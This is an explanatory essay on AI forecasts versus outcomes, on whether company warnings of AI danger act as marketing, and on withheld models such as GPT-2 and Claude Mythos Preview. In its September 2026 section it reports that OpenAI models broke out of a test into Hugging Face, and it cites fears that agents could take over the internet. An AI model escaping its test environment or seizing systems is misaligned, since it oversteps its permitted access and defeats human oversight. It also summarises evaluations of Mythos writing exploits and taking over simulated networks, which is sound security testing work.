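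The settings of a test can have a similar effect, as they did with OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, later measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power for its headline score. By the end of 2025, the best models scored about 40%.

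These cases cannot show how often companies inflate claims about their products, because they are famous for claims that were wrong, and journalists rarely write about announcements that turn out to be accurate. In the video and FrontierMath cases, though, the companies soon had systems that could do what they had shown or claimed, so the exaggeration was mostly about timing.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

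The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited that article and compared his own and others' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The other forecasts came from LEAP (a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025), a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*, and statements by company leaders.

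The general public and the superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months arrived in six to eighteen.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most others) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
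| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
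| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Date when AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Task length in the third row means the time a skilled person would need. The last row refers to problems like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

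Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles every few months, it rises from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to rise from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects it to gain only two points each time will soon forecast far too low.

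Todd has a stake in this result, because it defends an article that critics had called hype and he writes a newsletter whose readers care about fast AI progress. He does report forecasts that count against his case, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that may prove too high. A more serious problem is that the table's rows are not independent, because the same burst of progress raised the mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue. The table is therefore closer to one or two observations than to six.

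How accurate forecasters look also depends on which questions they are asked. Most expected AI to have no large effect on total economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. So forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores did not necessarily underestimate its effect on the economy.

Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong, at least for forecasts one year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills. Their clear misses were underestimates, as Todd describes. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

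*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group, was unusual in predicting faster progress than has occurred. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then surpasses people in every field during 2027. In February 2026, two members of the group calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

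### Three executives and their deadlines

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known of these forecasts on 10 March 2025. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he expected a world in three to six months where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but did not say whose code he meant.

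Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked Amodei's forecast a little over seven months later, using the most generous reading, that he meant only his own company. It estimated that AI had written closer to 50% of the code that Anthropic staff had merged (accepted into the shared codebase), though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with staff, so outsiders could not check it. By then Amodei had said in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When pressed, he said it held on many teams, but "not uniformly".

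In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave a lower and more careful figure, "more than 80%" of merged code in May 2026, though the two figures may be based on different counting methods.

The share of code written by AI was lower still outside Anthropic. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which programmers estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming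 tools. These figures measure different things, but none supports a figure of 90% across the industry.

On the generous reading, Amodei's prediction probably came true at least eight months late. He was still right that a very large change was coming. Before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. The share of code written by AI is also a weaker measure of productivity than it seems, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

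Elon Musk's forecasts have fared worse. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk had simply moved the date. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply. Musk's wording makes his forecasts hard to settle, because by autumn 2026 AI had solved problems that no human had, but still invented facts in ways that most people would not.

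Marcus's own record is mixed. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year, and *2025 in AI predictions*, an online scorecard, marks this as correct. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with a financial interest in AI, forecast that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt turned out to be right.

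AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the leaders much lower marks than Todd does. Of the five prominent forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses included Amodei's forecast, Musk's, and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions and gives no credit for being nearly right, so it counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a failure, while Todd's looser scoring treats it as slightly optimistic.

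### How large a discount?

Dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait makes these records comparable. A ratio of 2 means something took twice as long as the forecaster expected, and a ratio below 1 means it came early.

| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 3 to 6 months | Probably over 14 months | Over 2 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 20 months | Over 29 months | Over 1.4 |
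| *AI 2027*: overall pace | Various | Various | About 1.3 |
| Todd: near-perfect score on FrontierMath | About 5 years | About 1 year | About 0.2 |
| AI researchers: a major open problem in mathematics | About 29 years | 21 months | About 0.06 |

Doubling the time that company leaders said advances would take, or tripling their shortest estimates, would have given fairly accurate forecasts in this period. Someone who ignored the leaders because of their financial interests and relied on the typical researcher instead would have been wrong about mathematics by decades. The leaders may have predicted better because they saw unreleased models and knew how much money was going into the next ones.

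They may also have been lucky. People who always predict fast progress look insightful when progress is fast, and eighteen months of it is too short to tell insight from habitual optimism. In 1958, the Navy expected to build a perceptron that could read and write in about a year, and doubling that estimate would have been far too small a correction.

Claims about a single product or result have to be judged differently. Weil's post described something that had supposedly already happened, so there was no predicted date to push back. Readers had good reason to discount the claim almost entirely until someone outside OpenAI had checked it, which took only a few days. The unit distance proof needed only a small discount from the start, because nine outsiders had checked it before the announcement.

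In early 2025, Anthropic made its most ambitious official forecast, saying it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research takes this to mean the systems Amodei has described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The forecast will soon test the rule for dates, which would double the wait of about two years and put these systems in early 2029.

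## Are warnings of AI danger a form of marketing?

Amodei, Altman and Musk have made bold forecasts about what AI will do, and all three have also warned that it could cause a catastrophe. Critics often call these warnings marketing. They may mean any of four things:

- Executives warn of danger in order to sell AI (the sales thesis).
- Warnings advertise AI's power, whatever the speaker's motive (the criti-hype thesis).
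- Companies warn of danger to get rules that burden their rivals (the rivals thesis).
- Warnings about the future draw attention away from harm that AI does now (the distraction thesis).

Each would lead an observer to expect something different.

| Thesis | Which companies warn | When | To whom | At what cost to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Most of those with powerful AI to sell | While raising money | Investors and customers | Little |
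| Criti-hype | Any, and their critics too | At any time | Anyone, as long as investors and customers hear it | Any |
| Rivals | Those that can bear the rules more easily than others | When rules are under discussion | Lawmakers | Some, if rivals pay more |
| Distraction | Those facing rules on present harms | When such rules are close | Lawmakers and journalists | Little |

All four can apply even when the speaker is honest and the danger is real, just as a locksmith who warns of burglars may be right about them and still want to sell locks.

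### Fear as a sales pitch

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, the computer scientist and Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng argues that some warnings of AI danger are a form of marketing. He writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, who may reason that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. A warning is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company promise that its own AI, unlike its competitors', will be safe. Ng has watched people make mild statements about danger, receive praise and become more alarmist over time, which sounds more like motivated belief than lying.

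Many of the largest sellers of AI do not warn of its dangers, though most sellers probably would if warnings increased sales. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not, although his chief technology officer did. Nadella told *Wired* the next month that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI and so profits from almost anyone's faith in the technology. He compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

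A narrower version of the thesis passes this test. Talk about pesticides helps organic farmers, though not most farmers, and a company known for caution, such as Anthropic, may benefit from fear of AI in the same way. In January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on AI's dangers, Quartz described his warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

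The timing of the warnings, at least until 2026, doesn't fit well with the claim that they are marketing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points to a written record of Amodei debating the risk of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

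Both men then sounded more cheerful as their companies grew, the opposite of what executives would have done if they thought fear raised money. Altman said in November 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* named only one specific downside of AI, disruption to jobs. Amodei published his most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, a month before Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic.

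Warnings of AI danger may have been better at raising money from a few worried donors than from ordinary investors. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat" the year before. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk became a major early funder of OpenAI. Altman may have believed what he wrote, but fear of AI helped fund OpenAI before it had any customers.

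Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey, but that bias would have to be very strong to produce this result if most of the field were unworried.

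Others have risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to former employees' shares after a public outcry, so he did not lose his. By contrast, executives who signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave up nothing and did not commit their companies to anything.

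Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and is not a neutral judge, concludes that the marketing stories are "clearly false". His evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the fear. It is weaker evidence about how they use that fear, because a belief someone has held since 2013 can become profitable in 2026, which may give them more reasons to talk about it.

### Free advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, avoided questions of motive when he coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. It means criticism that accepts a technology's inflated promises and turns them into dangers. For example, a social media company may tell advertisers that it can steer what people buy. If a critic believes the company and writes a book about how it controls people's minds, the book serves as a recommendation to advertisers. Vinsel borrowed a related phrase, "wishful worries",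 from the historian David Brock, who defined them as "problems that it would be nice to have".

Bender and Hanna apply much the same reasoning to AI in *The AI Con*. They argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse both believe companies are close to building superhuman minds, and that both groups make ordinary software look more impressive than it is.

The communication scholar Michael Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of AI danger are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it. This is the version of the marketing argument that is hardest to refute. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He accepts that the risks may be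 real.

This thesis is about how listeners respond to warnings, so evidence about executives' sincerity cannot refute it. Supporting it requires evidence that people who hear warnings come to think AI is more useful or become more willing to pay for it. Serazio provides none, and some of his own research suggests the opposite. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, in advertisements that offered help with book clubs and children's fan letters. Companies therefore seem to choose convenience over danger when they pay for the message. Investors may respond differently from television viewers, since an investor can profit from a product that frightens the public.

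Whether a warning counts as criti-hype also depends on whether it exaggerates what the technology can do. A physicist who warned about nuclear weapons in 1946 also drew attention to their power, but few people would call that hype, because the weapons really were that powerful. Vinsel wrote before ChatGPT existed, and AI has since exceeded most forecasts of its abilities. A warning based on what an AI system has already done is therefore harder to dismiss as criti-hype than one based on a company's predictions about its next system.

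Academics with no product to sell can also adopt inflated ideas about AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. They found that a considerable proportion defined dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness or moral feeling, often with little support. One article described AI developing motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Such definitions make the danger sound more like science fiction than it needs to, because a program could break into a computer network without having any feelings. The review left out blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and his co-authors acknowledge dominate the debate, so it cannot show how well supported the best-known warnings are.

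### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern using American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they removed competitors for a day. The Baptists' sincere objections to drinking provided a respectable justification for laws that also increased the bootleggers' profits.

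Ng argues that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A large company can afford a compliance department whose cost would ruin a small company. Ng has a stake too, since he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups and describes himself as strongly in favour of open source. He admits that an individual's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about a rule's effects.

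The pause letter of March 2023, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who would have had to stop, did not sign. Elon Musk did, and in the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI, which could have used the six months to catch up. The theory that people warn of AI danger to hold back rivals therefore fits Musk well, though he had been giving similar warnings since 2014. It doesn't explain why academics signed, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had no competing model to sell.

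OpenAI's lobbying is mixed evidence for the view that warnings of AI danger are marketing. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Licensing is a well-known way to keep out competitors, though he added that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. *Time* magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licences to keep out rivals would not have changed its mind as the number of rivals grew. It seems more likely that OpenAI supported strict rules while they were distant and opposed them once they might apply.

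California's bill SB 1047 would have regulated AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Most start-ups would have escaped its main duties, although critics feared that it would discourage large companies from releasing open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. If OpenAI and Google had been warning of danger in order to get burdensome rules, they would probably have preferred the bill to no rule.

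Anthropic fits the thesis better, though not in its usual form. Amodei writes that the company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California's law spares small competitors its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The rules can still favour Anthropic over its large competitors. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its slower-moving rivals more. But a company that sincerely thought these practices necessary would also adopt them and ask the government to require them.

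### Extinction and everyday harm

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes the most developed case for the distraction thesis. Its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril, compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which make present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and that they portray themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

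Bender and Timnit Gebru had raised a similar objection within days of the pause letter. The letter cited their research on the harms of language models to support its warnings about superhuman machines, and they replied that the real harms came from what companies were already doing.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from the European Union. Before 2023, official lists of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had agreed to. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

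The order of events does not fit this account well. European lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023. They kept its rules on discrimination and other present harms, and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission formally proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses only in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and it cited the cost to business and unfinished technical standards, not extinction. Bareis and colleagues also describe von der Leyen's speech as a sign of the warnings' influence, and report critics' complaint that bills such as SB 1047 steer politicians towards speculative threats. It is fair to say that the warnings gave politicians another topic, but neither work shows that politicians dropped the topic of present harms.

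Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk from AI distract the public from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* appeared in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not later choose an analysis to suit the results. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others read headlines about its benefits.

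Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but their worry about immediate harms stayed high. If people could only worry about AI so much, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with.

This is strong evidence against the claim that extinction stories make the public forget about everyday harms, at least in the short run. But a survey participant can worry about both at once, whereas a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only one front page. Reading a few headlines is also different from years of news coverage. A better test of whether extinction stories draw political attention away from everyday harms would count hearings, bills and budgets for each kind of harm before and after the 2023 letters,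 and compare the changes with those in a similar field that had no such letters.

Kayser-Bril's comparison with other industries also raises a problem for the thesis. He points out that the nuclear energy industry, which knows a lot about catastrophic risk, has always played it down. If talking about disaster were a good defence against regulation, nuclear companies would presumably have started doing it decades ago.

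### September 2026

The warnings became much louder in the summer of 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic called in early June for AI development to slow or pause. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Altman suggested later that month that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of development.

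On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

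Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied the same day. He called Coxon correct and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's article for the news site TNW, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He considered current models low-risk, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), but worried about a superintelligence that might emerge from AI systems improving themselves. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) included the probability but left out the ten-year period and his view that current models were low-risk.

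People outside the companies also gave warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic would do at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to then seek an agreement with countries such as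 China.

Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed and promised similar outside oversight. President Trump said on Sunday that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen.

Critics soon pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Serazio linked the warnings to the trillion-dollar sums involved, while Karpf believed that Amodei was sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". The timing is weaker evidence of a marketing motive than it looks, because the companies had been preparing their offerings for months. Any warning prompted by the July break-in would have come before a share sale, whatever its motive.

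The content of the warnings is more informative, because a company using fear to sell would want to add that its own AI was under control. Hubinger said in public that his employer, Anthropic, had no plan for the danger he was describing, which is hard to read as a sales pitch. Coxon accused both companies of irresponsibility and, by Alexander's account, probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. However, he did gain an enormous audience. The warnings also created a political problem for the companies, because Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

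Amodei's essay is harder to classify, because he had changed his mind. In January he had called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and even in September he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He says that the older models were too weak to learn much from, and that progress had sped up over the summer. A cynic would reply that Anthropic was behind in 2023 and, as Karpf notes, was winning by September 2026, when a slowdown would help to preserve its lead. Either motive would have led him to write the same essay at the same time. Amodei recommends a coordinated slowdown partly because companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

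This proposal is the best support for the rivals thesis. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but if all the leaders slow down together, they keep their positions and spend less on racing each other. That is also why competition law normally forbids companies from agreeing to hold back. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from that law "a ruse". Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them.

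The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he argues that each of the three rival CEOs sincerely believes the world would be best off if his own company won, and that this belief happens to match his selfish interests. That is plausible, and it is also what we would expect if self-interest had shaped their beliefs. But their sincerity does little to reassure anyone worried about competition, because an agreement among sincere executives can keep out a newcomer as effectively as an agreement among cynical ones.

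Whether the agreement would do so depends on its details, such as who sets the limits and whether they apply to small companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, since they could earn far more by joining the company. Karpf also notes that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model work inside banks because the law requires it.

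The September warnings do little to support the distraction thesis, because they began with a break-in that had already happened and increased the pressure for rules that would apply to the companies immediately. As for criti-hype, Amodei's description of the break-in rests on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, while his fear for the whole internet is a forecast about more powerful models. The forecast is the part that might impress an investor, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

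It is also unclear how much the warnings have cost Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) says that outside evaluators had started work and that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It also proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Outsiders cannot easily check how much revenue the company gave up, and it went ahead with its share offering that month.

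## What happened when companies called a model too dangerous to release?

Some companies have gone beyond warnings and kept a model from the public. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, in 2026. Withholding a model can lose a company customers, but it also attracts attention, and critics called both decisions publicity stunts.

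| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company claimed | People could use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | People could use it to find and attack unknown flaws in the most widely used software |
| What it withheld | The full model, for nine months | The model, except from chosen partners, and details of flaws nobody had fixed yet |
| What outsiders could check | Sample texts, test scores and smaller versions | A few repaired flaws, a government institute's tests and partners' reports |
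| What critics said | The model was nothing special | Error rates were missing, and cheaper models could do much of the work |
| What happened next | Little known misuse of GPT-2 itself | More evidence of the model's skill, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks that were not novel |

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the full model.

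The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also listed faults, such as stories in which fires burned under water. But it had chosen the sample texts by hand, so readers saw better writing than the model usually produced. Even on familiar topics, the model wrote something reasonable only about half the time.

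Many academics objected. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their two main complaints: that GPT-2 was only a larger version of an earlier model, and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it secret except to generate "media hype". Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point, because people outside the field were amazed by what the model could do.

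Howard was undecided about withholding the model. He estimated that anyone could train a similar one in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. A government planning a propaganda campaign could easily afford that, but many of the people who might build defences could not. Withholding the model would therefore give a few months to prepare, but the public would understand the tool less well.

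His estimate of the delay was about right. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, though none had released a full-sized copy. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Meanwhile, outside researchers tested whether the fears were realistic. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. These results supported OpenAI's claim about what GPT-2 could do but did not show that anyone was using it that way.

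OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model, and admitted that it could not know of every threat. The report is weaker evidence about the full model than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions until that day.

Better evidence that people misused language models came from GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. The misuse often took forms OpenAI had not expected. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies.

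OpenAI has since become more critical of its decision. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected very powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear "a misplaced worry", but added that it had taught the company to release models in stages.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes the 2025 account. He wrote on X that the decision had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He accepts that an immediate release would probably have done little harm, but argues that OpenAI could not have known this at the time.

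Brundage and OpenAI both have a stake in this history. Brundage was defending his own work, while OpenAI now earns its money by releasing models and benefits if people think long delays are unnecessary. Still, OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do but seems to have overestimated the damage that would follow, since nobody has produced good evidence that the model did serious harm in the seven years since its release.

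### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, which are attacks that use such flaws. Anthropic's previous best model produced a working exploit for already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic staff with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

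Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies and open-source developers who would use the model to repair important software before attackers had a similar one. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, and publishing the others would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents they were keeping secret. Changing a document changes its hash, so once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can confirm that the company had written it by April and hasn't changed it since. But the hashes don't show whether a discovery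 is important.

Anthropic also paid security experts to review 198 of Mythos's reports. In 89% of cases, they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model did. This suggests that the model's severity ratings were not inflated, but it does not show how often the model reported flaws that did not exist.

The first detailed independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed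 an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

This network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The increase from three successes in ten to six could easily be luck, but the newer version also solved a second simulation three times, which no model had managed before.

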